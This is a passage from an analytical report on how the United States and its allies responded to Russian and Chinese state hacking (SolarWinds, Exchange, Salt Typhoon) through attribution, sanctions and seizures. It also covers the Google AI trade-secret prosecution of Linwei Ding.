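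This is unusually good evidence about deterrence, because the same service went after the same kind of target within weeks of the penalty. The White House had warned that it could use its new powers to impose further penalties if Russia continued. Yet the United States announced no new sanctions over the campaign against the resellers. One official dismissed it to reporters as ordinary surveillance that Russia and other governments attempt every day.

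In late November 2023 the SVR broke into Microsoft. It guessed the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check, and used that account's permissions to reach the email of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal teams. The hackers first searched for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. In March it reported that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code and internal systems. In April the US cyber agency CISA said that they had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, and ordered those agencies to replace any exposed passwords. The technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise had disclosed a similar theft of emails in January.

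The US government does not appear to have imposed any penalty specifically for the Microsoft intrusion. By then Russia was under such heavy sanctions over Ukraine that another listing would have had little effect, and the SVR could reasonably have expected almost no penalty for spying.

### Whether the United States had grounds to punish it

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, argued in December 2020 that the United States had no principled basis for complaint because it also hacks foreign government networks on a huge scale. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 also described the National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign buyers and installing backdoors. On this view, Russia had been good at something both countries do, and the sensible response was better security.

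Officials replied that SolarWinds was too large to count as normal spying. Neuberger called it "broad and indiscriminate" and said that access on this scale could also become disruptive, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it was not "espionage as usual" because, to help one country's intelligence service, it had weakened software that everyone depends on.

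The word "indiscriminate" fits how the hackers distributed the backdoor, which they sent to thousands of organisations they had no interest in, but they seem to have used it selectively. SolarWinds considered the attack highly targeted. Dmitri Alperovitch and Ian Ward, writing in Lawfare in March 2021, gave the SVR some credit for shutting off its backdoor in networks it did not want. The complaint about possible disruption is also weaker than it sounds, since it applies to almost any intrusion.

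The better argument is that the operation harmed bystanders. Thousands of customers had to pay for investigations although the SVR never wanted their files, and people who come to distrust software updates may put off installing them, which helps other hackers. A backdoor in one intercepted shipment of routers doesn't do that kind of harm. The United States could therefore have condemned tampering with widely used updates without giving up most of its own spying. But it never stated this rule that clearly, and it combined the penalties for SolarWinds with penalties for so much else that Russia could not have inferred the rule.

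A rule limiting methods would still have let the SVR read the same emails by other means. Guessing passwords, as the SVR did at Microsoft, puts far fewer bystanders at risk and can be just as useful to a spy.

There is some evidence that the SVR avoided a second SolarWinds. From September 2023 it broke into servers running TeamCity, a program that companies use to build their software. This access could have let it tamper with those companies' products, but American, British and Polish agencies reported that December that they had not seen it do so. However, the SVR was still collecting the kind of access that had made SolarWinds possible, and the agencies may have caught it before it was ready to use that access.

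## The Exchange server compromise, 2021: a broad joint statement without sanctions

The United States soon had a chance to enforce a rule against methods that harm bystanders. In early 2021 hackers linked to the MSS broke into tens of thousands of email servers worldwide, many belonging to organisations that China had no obvious reason to spy on. On 19 July, three months after the penalties on Russia, the United States and its allies publicly blamed China. More countries took part than in any earlier accusation of this kind, but none announced sanctions or expulsions over the compromise.

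### From quiet theft to mass break-in

Many organisations run their email on their own computers with a Microsoft program called Exchange Server. According to American prosecutors, a group of hackers began exploiting flaws in the program in late 2020. Microsoft, which named the group Hafnium, disclosed the campaign on 2 March 2021 and released a fix.

According to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*, the theft of email looked stealthy and targeted for much of January and February. In late February, hackers began planting web shells on apparently any Exchange server they could reach. A web shell is a program that lets an intruder control a server remotely and return later, even after the owner has fixed the original flaw. The hackers may have learned that a fix was coming and rushed to secure their access first, but no government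 has publicly explained the change.

This later phase looked reckless because it left thousands of servers open to people with no connection to Chinese intelligence. The SVR, by contrast, had shut off its SolarWinds backdoor in networks it did not want. By 10 March the security firm ESET had seen at least ten hacking groups using the Exchange flaws. Andrews and Payne (2021), in *Australia joins international partners in attribution of malicious cyber activity to China*, wrote that criminals were still exploiting them in July. Many owners had not removed the web shells from their servers. Hundreds of American servers still had them at the end of March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, and in April a court allowed the government to remove them remotely.

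Official estimates of the scale vary a lot. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* puts it at more than 250,000 servers, while the White House spoke of tens of thousands of computers and networks. Karen Andrews, Australia's home affairs minister, put the worldwide total at about 30,000 businesses and organisations, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Attribution of malicious cyber activity to China's Ministry of State Security* (2021). The FBI later counted more than 12,700 organisations in the United States alone. The estimates differ partly because some count servers and others count organisations, and the British figure may include servers that were exposed but never breached.

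James Cleverly (2021), a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the attack had put about 3,000 British organisations at risk, but that he could not credibly estimate the economic damage. No government seems to have published an estimate of the worldwide cost.

### What each government was willing to say

The statements of 19 July came out together, but they did not all make the same accusation.

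| Issuer | Who compromised the servers? | Did it name the MSS? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | The MSS itself | Yes |
| United States | Hackers "affiliated with" the MSS | Yes |
| United Kingdom | "Chinese state-backed actors" | Only for other hacking |
| European Union | Unnamed hackers operating "from the territory of China" | No |
| NATO | It "acknowledged" the accusations by Canada, Britain and the United States | No |

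Australia named the culprit most bluntly, but the American statement was the most detailed, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) expressed high confidence in the attribution and accused the MSS of using contract hackers who ran extortion and theft schemes for their own profit. Some hackers with government ties had demanded multimillion-dollar ransoms from companies.

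Britain said the MSS was behind two other groups, APT40 and APT31. Its cyber security agency was almost certain that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible for the Exchange compromise, and thought it highly likely that Hafnium was linked to the Chinese state.

The EU's declaration, which Norway joined a week later, appears in full in Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021). It urges the Chinese authorities not to let anyone use their territory for malicious cyber activities, and to take reasonable steps to investigate. This is an odd request to make of a country whose own intelligence ministry is accused of the hacking, since it is what a government might ask of a country that had failed to catch its criminals.

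Bütikofer, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked in *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China* whether the Americans knew more than the EU did, or whether the EU was being timid towards Beijing. China had sanctioned him that March.

NATO made no attribution of its own and repeated that it was willing to hold a "constructive dialogue" with China. But American officials said its statement was the first time the alliance had condemned Chinese hacking.

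Cleverly told Parliament that 39 countries had spoken "with one voice" in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers. That number matches the total of the 27 EU members, the nine other countries then in NATO, and Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Around 30 of them therefore seem to have backed nothing stronger than the EU or NATO statement, and neither body directly accused the Chinese state of the compromise in its statement.

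### Charges over an older campaign

On the same day, the Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese nationals, three of them alleged officers of the MSS's branch in Hainan province. When a reporter asked that afternoon whether trade was a reason to avoid sanctions, the president's press secretary cited the charges as a way of "imposing costs", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, July 19, 2021* (2021).

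But the charges were for break-ins unrelated to Exchange, carried out between 2011 and 2018 at companies, universities and government bodies in the United States and eleven other countries. The hackers allegedly sought material such as research on an Ebola vaccine. Marañon (2021), in *Justice Department Charges Four Chinese Nationals Working for Global Intrusion Campaign*, notes that a grand jury returned the indictment in May and the department unsealed it on 16 July, three days before the joint statements. The first public charges over Exchange came four years later.

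In April, the United States had imposed expulsions and financial sanctions on Russia, partly because of SolarWinds. China received no comparable penalty for the Exchange compromise. SolarWinds had exposed more sensitive targets, but the Exchange hackers compromised far more organisations and did more to help criminals.

### Officials' reasons and China's reply

Reporters asked about the difference before the statements were published. An official replied that no single action, and no country acting alone, could change China's behaviour, so the government had concentrated on getting allies' support first. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) also records the official's reasons for taking four and a half months to blame China. The government had wanted to be highly confident in the attribution, to have technical advice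 to publish with the accusation, and to have time to share its evidence with other countries. The government did not rule out further action.

President Biden gave a different answer the next day. Asked why he had not sanctioned China, he said that "they're still determining exactly what happened", according to the Washington Examiner's *US blames China for Microsoft hack and other cyber schemes*. He added that, as he understood it, the Chinese government was protecting the hackers, and perhaps accommodating them, rather than doing the hacking itself. His officials had just said that the MSS knowingly used contract hackers, and Psaki had to restate the official attribution a few hours later.

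In London, Cleverly called the joint statement a "precursor" that would legitimise further measures, but would not say what they might be. One MP told him that China no longer feared being caught because the sanctions were so weak. Another asked whether China had done anything to close down APT10 after Britain and its allies denounced the group in 2018, but Cleverly did not answer. In Canberra, a reporter asked Andrews whether China would get away with it "scot-free". She said it would not, because it had suffered "significant reputational damage".

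China's mission to the EU called the allegations groundless and said that China was itself a major victim, according to CGTN's *Chinese Mission to EU on so-called Chinese malicious cyber activities* (2021). It cited a Chinese report that about 52,000 foreign servers had controlled some 5.31 million computers in mainland China in 2020, and that the three countries hosting the worst of these servers all belonged to NATO. The servers' locations don't show who was using them, since hackers often rent or hijack machines abroad.

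### Why the response was so mild

Many people in Washington suspected that trade was the reason. A reporter pointed out to Psaki that the United States imported about $435 billion of goods from China and only $16 billion from Russia. She replied that economic considerations were not holding the government back, but the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s response to China hack seen as tepid* (2021) shows that critics were unconvinced.

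Trade plausibly explains the lack of heavy penalties, since anything like the limits on Russian debt would have risked expensive retaliation from an economy much larger than Russia's. It doesn't explain the lack of light penalties well, because freezing a hacking contractor's assets would have cost American importers nothing. The United States was also willing to annoy Beijing over other matters. In the same month as the joint statement, it sanctioned seven Chinese officials over Hong Kong and put 14 Chinese companies and other organisations on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang.

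The wish for allied unity explains much of the wording. EU declarations, like EU sanctions, need every member government's agreement, and some of them were anxious to protect their relations with China. But the United States could have joined a mild common position and added its own penalties. It had done roughly that over SolarWinds in April, when more than 30 countries, by Australia's count, joined in holding Russia to account. Some European governments might have stayed away in July if the plan had included sanctions, though no official has said so publicly.

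The allies-first argument also implied that further action would follow. In November 2022, sixteen months after the joint statement, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was still asking Congress, in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), to make the Treasury use the 2015 sanctions order against Chinese organisations involved in state-sponsored hacking.

Biden's uncertainty about who did the hacking is the least convincing explanation for the lack of sanctions. American sanctions can also cover people who merely support hacking, as the April listings of Russian companies had shown. A more practical difficulty may have been that officials knew the MSS was responsible but did not yet know which people or companies to list. They could have sanctioned the ministry itself, as they had the GRU and the FSB, but that would have been a much bigger diplomatic step than freezing the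 assets of a few contractors.

Officials probably thought that small penalties would achieve little and that large ones were too risky. That may have been a reasonable judgement about China, but it weakened deterrence. A Chinese official who compared April with July could conclude that even a confident public accusation by the United States was unlikely to lead to a penalty.

### The arrest of Xu Zewei

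The first known personal consequence came in July 2025, when Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Milan's Malpensa airport at the request of the United States. He was on holiday, The Record reported. American prosecutors then made public an indictment against him and another Chinese national, Zhang Yu, who remains at large.

Prosecutors say Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, one of many private companies that hack for the Chinese government, and that officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed him. In February 2020 one officer allegedly told him to get into the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists at a Texas university who were researching COVID-19. A year later, according to the indictment, he and others used the Exchange flaws to break into a second Texas university and an international law firm, whose mailboxes they searched for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

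Prosecutors allege that on 28 February 2021, during the mass break-ins, Xu reported his successes to a Shanghai officer, who told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. If they can prove this, they will have shown that contractors and officers were working together, and the distinction Biden drew in 2021 will hardly matter.

Xu's Italian lawyer argued that the Americans had the wrong man. After months of proceedings, Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, and he appeared in court in Houston two days later. He faces nine counts. The three for wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud carry up to 20 years each. He pleaded not guilty, according to TechCrunch's *Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*, and at last report he was in custody awaiting trial.

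His arrest shows that a contractor can still face prison for an operation years later if he visits a country that cooperates with the United States. It doesn't show that this is likely. Xu appears to be the only one in custody of at least 25 people whom the United States publicly charged between 2021 and 2025 with hacking for the Chinese state. The 25 are the four Hainan defendants, Xu, Zhang, seven alleged members of APT31, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*, and 12 contractors and police officers, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*.

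Secret charges may worry contractors more than public ones, because a hacker who hasn't been publicly charged doesn't know which countries to avoid and can't tell whether a holiday in Italy is safe. Sanctions can undermine that secrecy. Listing Xu's employer in 2021 would have warned him to stay at home. The Chinese state loses little either way, though it may have to pay contractors more for the risk, and it has to worry about what they might tell investigators if arrested.

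### Later operations against Microsoft products

Chinese hackers kept attacking Microsoft's customers after 2021. In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on the company's cloud service, using a stolen Microsoft key to forge log-ins. The US State Department noticed in June, and in July Microsoft publicly blamed hackers based in China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, reported in 2024 that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The board criticised Microsoft's security most harshly. The United States does not appear to have sanctioned or charged anyone specifically for this operation.

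Storm-0558 had a stolen key and a short list of senior officials to target, so it had no reason to break into thousands of other mailboxes. Its careful choice of victims is therefore weak evidence that the condemnation of 2021 had taught Chinese hackers to spare bystanders.

APT31, which Britain and the EU had named in the joint statements of July 2021, did not face sanctions until March 2024. Britain then sanctioned two people and a front company linked to the group, according to JURIST's *UK holds China state-affiliated organizations responsible for cyber campaigns targeting democratic institutions* (2024). The United States sanctioned two of the seven alleged members it charged at the same time. These penalties were for other operations, such as spying on politicians.

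In May 2025 the Czech government blamed APT31 for hacking its foreign ministry. The EU supported the accusation, referred to its 2021 appeal and said that malicious cyber activity linked to China had increased in recent years, according to *Cyber* (2025) by Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Euronews reported that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, threatened sanctions.

Two months later, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft dated the first attempts to 7 July 2025, just after Xu's arrest, and on 22 July it blamed three groups based in China. One was APT31, which Microsoft calls Violet Typhoon, and another used the access to spread ransomware. The security firm Eye Security found more than 400 compromised systems, and the victims included the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons.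 China denied involvement.

The SharePoint attacks resembled the Exchange compromise in the features that governments had condemned in 2021, including widespread break-ins and ransomware. Microsoft's attribution of some of the activity to APT31 is not a government finding, but if it is right, two public accusations and the 2024 sanctions had not made the group give up this kind of operation.

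## Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2026: sanctions prepared and then shelved

In the autumn of 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got deep into the networks of several US phone companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon, and the US government linked it to the MSS, the ministry it had blamed for the Exchange compromise three years earlier. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned one company that had worked on the operation. It later prepared sanctions on the MSS itself, but in December 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had shelved them to protect a trade truce with China.

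### What the hackers reached

Salt Typhoon had been active since at least 2019, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* reported that the group broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected audio and data from prominent officials, including Donald Trump, then president-elect.

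Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers also reached the platforms phone companies use to handle wiretap requests. A list of the numbers American investigators are tapping would be very useful to the MSS, because it might reveal which of its agents the investigators have discovered.

An FBI official said the group had probably "stolen information from nearly every American", according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). The official presumably meant call records rather than the contents of calls, because the FBI and CISA had said in November 2024 that the hackers stole customers' call records but listened to only a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics.

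The campaign also extended well beyond American phone companies. In August 2025 the NSA (2025) and its partners listed government, transport, hotel and military networks around the world among the targets. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) says the purpose was to let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements, which would explain why hotels were targeted.

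All of this was espionage, and there is no public evidence that the hackers interrupted phone service. It resembled the 2015 theft of American personnel records, which the Obama administration declined to punish because it regarded the theft as traditional intelligence work.

### The penalties

The FBI and CISA blamed hackers affiliated with China in October 2024, within weeks of the first press reports. On 17 January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company that it said had been directly involved in the hacks and had strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks* called the sanctions the first formal attribution of the campaign.

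On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker affiliated with the MSS, over a separate break-in at the Treasury itself. That intrusion had exposed thousands of files, including some on computers used by the outgoing Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. The legal ground for sanctioning Yin was unauthorised access, which President Biden had added the day before. The Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe under a ground that covers harm to computers supporting critical infrastructure.

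Biden left office three days later. An outgoing government doesn't have to deal with the other side's reply, which may be one reason Obama also punished Russia for the election hack in his last weeks as president. The new administration continued the penalties at first. In March 2025 the Treasury sanctioned another Chinese hacker, Zhou Shuai, and his company, and prosecutors charged Zhou and Yin.

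In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that named Sichuan Juxinhe and two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. According to the NSA, all three supplied the MSS and the Chinese army. The advisory described the hackers' methods and explained how companies could find the hackers and remove them from their networks, but it carried no penalty.

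| Date | Issuer | Target | Measure | Over Salt Typhoon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January 2025 | United States | Integrity Technology Group | Sanctions | No |
| 17 January 2025 | United States | Sichuan Juxinhe | Sanctions | Yes |
| 17 January 2025 | United States | Yin Kecheng | Sanctions | No |
| 27 August 2025 | 13 countries | Three companies | Advisory only | Yes |
| 9 December 2025 | United Kingdom | i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group | Sanctions | No |
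| 16 March 2026 | European Union | The same two companies and i-Soon's two co-founders | Sanctions | No |

The British and European listings were for activity other than Salt Typhoon. Britain mentioned the campaign when it announced its sanctions, but it listed i-Soon for attacks on more than 80 government and company systems and Integrity Technology Group for running a covert network used by other hackers. The EU gave similar reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Sanctions Chinese and Iranian Companies for Cyberattacks* (2026), and held that Integrity had enabled the hacking of more than 65,000 devices in six member states. The Council of the EU (2026) also accused Wu Haibo, one of i-Soon's founders, of directing attempted attacks. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) presented the listings as action against the private companies that equip hackers.

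Britain could probably have used its urgent procedure to copy the American listing of Sichuan Juxinhe, and its cyber agency had signed the August advisory. The government did not explain why it left the company out, but it stressed in its announcement that China had delivered almost a third of the world's economic growth over the past decade.

The freeze on Sichuan Juxinhe therefore appears to be the only sanction imposed over Salt Typhoon. Nobody has published an estimate of what it cost the company. The company's known customers are Chinese state agencies, which can still pay it in China, so it may have lost very little.

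The sanction did not visibly slow the hackers either. About a month later, in mid-February 2025, hackers compromised three network devices at a Canadian telecoms company, according to Canada's cyber security agency, which thought Salt Typhoon was probably responsible.

### The plan to sanction the MSS

The United States and China spent much of 2025 in a trade war. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. Washington would not impose a threatened 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and China would hold off on a licensing system for rare earth exports, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) reported that the United States also postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions to many affiliates of listed Chinese companies.

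On 3 December the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, and that it would not introduce major new export controls against China. Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025) relays much of the newspaper's account. The sanctions would have covered the MSS and contractors it allegedly used for the campaign. According to The Daily Beast, which drew on the same report, officials had already drafted the measures. Several people told the Financial Times that the administration now wanted "stability" until the United States depended less on Chinese rare earths. Trump was also due to visit Beijing in April and did not want to put the trip at risk.

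The White House had also made it harder for any one department to act alone by giving Stephen Miller, its deputy chief of staff, the job of ensuring that nobody did anything to threaten the truce. It did so after the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that a White House memo about the Chinese technology company Alibaba had taken him by surprise. Bessent had led the trade talks with China, and his department also imposes cyber sanctions, so any official who wanted to punish the MSS had to persuade him to risk his own deal.

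The decision frustrated officials who favoured a harder line on China. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Financial Times that he feared it was "simply concessions masquerading as strategy". CNAS's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) argued that the decision sent the wrong message to Beijing and to Asian allies, whom Washington was asking to do more for their own defence.

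Matt Pearl of CSIS was less alarmed, though he said it would be unfortunate if this were more than a short-term tactic. He told Axios (*How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*) that earlier administrations had often toned down actions against China during trade negotiations, and that charges, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations remained available.

The decision to shelve the sanctions is easier to defend because they would probably have done the MSS little harm. The American freeze on the GRU's assets had done little to that agency, and the MSS probably has no more money within American reach than the GRU did. Sanctions might have made foreign banks and suppliers warier of the ministry's front companies, but most of their effect would have been diplomatic. Renewed limits on rare earths, by contrast, could have stopped production at American factories.

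### China's hold over rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. Other countries have the ore, but building mines, refineries and magnet factories takes years.

China had already begun requiring licences for some of these exports in April 2025, and the following month Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant because it had run short of magnets. In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). These were the controls it suspended under the truce.

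The suspension ran only until 10 November 2026, and the truce as a whole was meant to last one year (Fortune, 2025). A short truce suits the side with the stronger threat, because the other side has to keep behaving well to get it renewed.

China also used export controls during the truce. On 22 June 2026 it banned sales of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, in response to what it called a "wrongful expansion" of American restrictions on Chinese technology firms. *China hits back at US 'ban' on its tech companies* (2026) lists drone makers and defence contractors among the ten, along with MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies that are part of the American effort to depend less on China.

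Sanctions on hackers have drawn a milder reaction. China called the British listings "political manipulation", Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025) reported, and told the EU to correct its approach. Neither protest seems to have led to trade retaliation, so American officials may have overestimated the risk of sanctioning a few more contractors. But the MSS is a government ministry, and nobody outside Beijing knows how China would have reacted to sanctions on it.

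### Other measures put on hold

Early in 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that the Commerce Department had also held back several measures before Trump's visit to Beijing. They included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on the sale of Chinese equipment to American data centres. Proposed bans on TP-Link routers, on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile, and on Chinese electric trucks and buses were on hold too.

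These measures were mainly precautions. Two of Reuters' sources said they were meant to keep China from collecting sensitive data or positioning itself to sabotage infrastructure. They would still have cost Chinese companies sales, and a ban on three Chinese state telecoms companies would have been a fitting response to a campaign against American telecoms companies. TP-Link, which is based in California and split from a Chinese firm in 2024, denies that it is under foreign control or poses a security risk.

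Two of the sources said that after the truce, managers told staff in the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that for China, stability meant no more export controls or other technology restrictions. She said China's threat to limit rare earths "ties the president's hands".

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, had voted in November 2025 to withdraw security rules it had introduced because of Salt Typhoon. The United States had therefore shelved the heavier penalties while also requiring less of the companies that were hacked.

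### How far to trust the account

The report that sanctions were halted comes from unnamed officials cited by the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the White House did not immediately respond. A Treasury spokesperson declined to comment to Axios, while an unnamed official said that the government was pursuing trade with China without compromising on security. No official seems to have confirmed publicly that sanctions on the MSS were ever ready, though the unnamed official's statement was not a denial.

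Later accounts by think tanks repeat the newspaper's report without independent confirmation. The Reuters investigation is better support because it describes the same policy at a different department, though its sources were also anonymous. No sanctions have been imposed on the MSS since then, which is also consistent with the newspaper's report.

The truce may not be the whole explanation. Two of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, had been slow to advance the technology measures for much of 2025, before the truce.

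Trump may also have regarded the hacking as normal. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American ones. "What they do, we do too," Trump said, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In 2015, Obama had said something similar about spying. But Trump's officials had apparently drafted sanctions for Salt Typhoon, so at least some of them thought it went beyond what states should tolerate.

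### Seizing the hackers' tools

The administration was more willing to interfere with Chinese hacking directly. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it and the FBI had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said a state-sponsored group called QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing, had created and run the platforms. QTFY's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the US Senate and the Justice Department.

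QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and QTRouter hid the Chinese origin of the hackers' traffic by sending it through other people's hijacked devices. Uren (2026) explains in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that both tools had specific domain names written into their code. A court could therefore let the government cut the tools off by seizing those domains.

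China denied the accusation the next day. Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the claim lacked evidence and accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's National Time Service Center to prepare for sabotage. Lin also called for talks between equals. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) described his remarks as a warning against "smearing" China. China seems not to have retaliated against American companies, even though banning rare earth sales to them was an obvious option.

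A seizure is mainly a disruption rather than a punishment, although the officials who announced the seizures spoke of imposing costs. Punishment works only if someone in Beijing notices the penalty, minds it and expects to avoid it by hacking less. Disruption takes a tool away from the hackers whether or not their government cares. In the inequality, punishment changes the right-hand side, while disruption reduces G, the gain, by cutting an operation short or making the hackers pay to rebuild.

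The sooner investigators find the tools, the more a disruption reduces the gain from using them. Uren counts this disruption as the third since December 2023 of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) used for Chinese state espionage. The first botnet, KV, had run for at least 22 months, and the second, Raptor Train, for 52. Suppose such a network costs $3 million to build and yields intelligence worth $1 million a month. Its owners would net $19 million over 22 months and $49 million over 52. Seizures would make rebuilding pointless only if investigators found each new network within three months.

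The hackers do rebuild. Uren reports that a sister network of the KV botnet more than doubled in size after the first disruption. QTFY also had a database of almost a decade of scanning results, and taking over a domain would not erase it.

Integrity Technology Group's case allows a direct comparison of sanctions and disruption. The United States disrupted the company's Raptor Train botnet in September 2024 and sanctioned the company the following January, and Britain and the EU later sanctioned it too. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more of its tools, Microscan and FishHub, which hackers working for the company had used to scan and sometimes break into critical infrastructure. The sanctions and the first disruption had not put the company out of business, but the seizure at least took away some of its tools.

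The August seizures came shortly before a Trump–Xi meeting planned for September. The administration evidently thought it could disrupt Chinese hacking without endangering the truce, but apparently thought sanctions on the MSS might endanger it.

### The chance of a penalty

Salt Typhoon shows that a reliable attribution may matter little by itself. The United States accused China within weeks and named a company within four months, and by the following summer 12 other countries had supported the finding. In the inequality, p was close to 1, so nearly all the uncertainty was in q, the chance that a penalty follows the blame.

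But q differs for each penalty. The United States froze one contractor's assets but has not sanctioned the ministry. A state estimating its expected cost has to treat the two separately. Suppose it sees a 90% chance of a penalty costing $1 million and a 5% chance of one costing $200 million. Its expected cost is $10.9 million. An observer who knew only that some penalty was 95% likely, and that penalties could reach $200 million, might estimate $190 million and wonder why the state was not deterred.

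The risk of retaliation makes heavy penalties less likely, so China's control of rare earths lowered q without making the hacking harder to detect. Frequent summits also discouraged sanctions. Trump and Xi met in October 2025 and in May, September and November 2026, so there was nearly always an upcoming meeting that sanctions might spoil.

Delaying sanctions can be useful if the other side has to concede something in return. In 2015 Obama held back sanctions before a visit by Xi and obtained a promise about trade secrets, whether or not China kept it. The known terms of the 2025 truce cover tariffs, rare earths, farm goods and fentanyl ingredients, but apparently not hacking, so China did not have to restrain the MSS to avoid the sanctions.

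The United States could still revive the Salt Typhoon sanctions, since officials reportedly paused the plan rather than cancelling it. It imposed sanctions over stolen intellectual property in October 2026, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), but under a separate law and not for Salt Typhoon. No penalty for the phone-company intrusions appears to have followed the November meeting.

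## Taking American AI technology, 2024 to 2026: the first penalties

No government appears to have publicly blamed another state for stealing the weights of a frontier AI model. The closest cases concern Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took trade secrets about AI hardware, and six Chinese companies that the United States accuses of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another without copying its weights. These cases show how the United States responds when it thinks that people in China have taken valuable AI technology, and the Ding case led to what seem to be the first sanctions for taking such technology.

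### The Google engineer

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips and network cards in Google's data centres, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They might help a company build the infrastructure to train large models but, unlike weights, wouldn't give it a trained model.

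While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could reproduce Google's technology, with some changes, to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and widened the case in February 2025 to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of charges covered the same documents. Unlike theft, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

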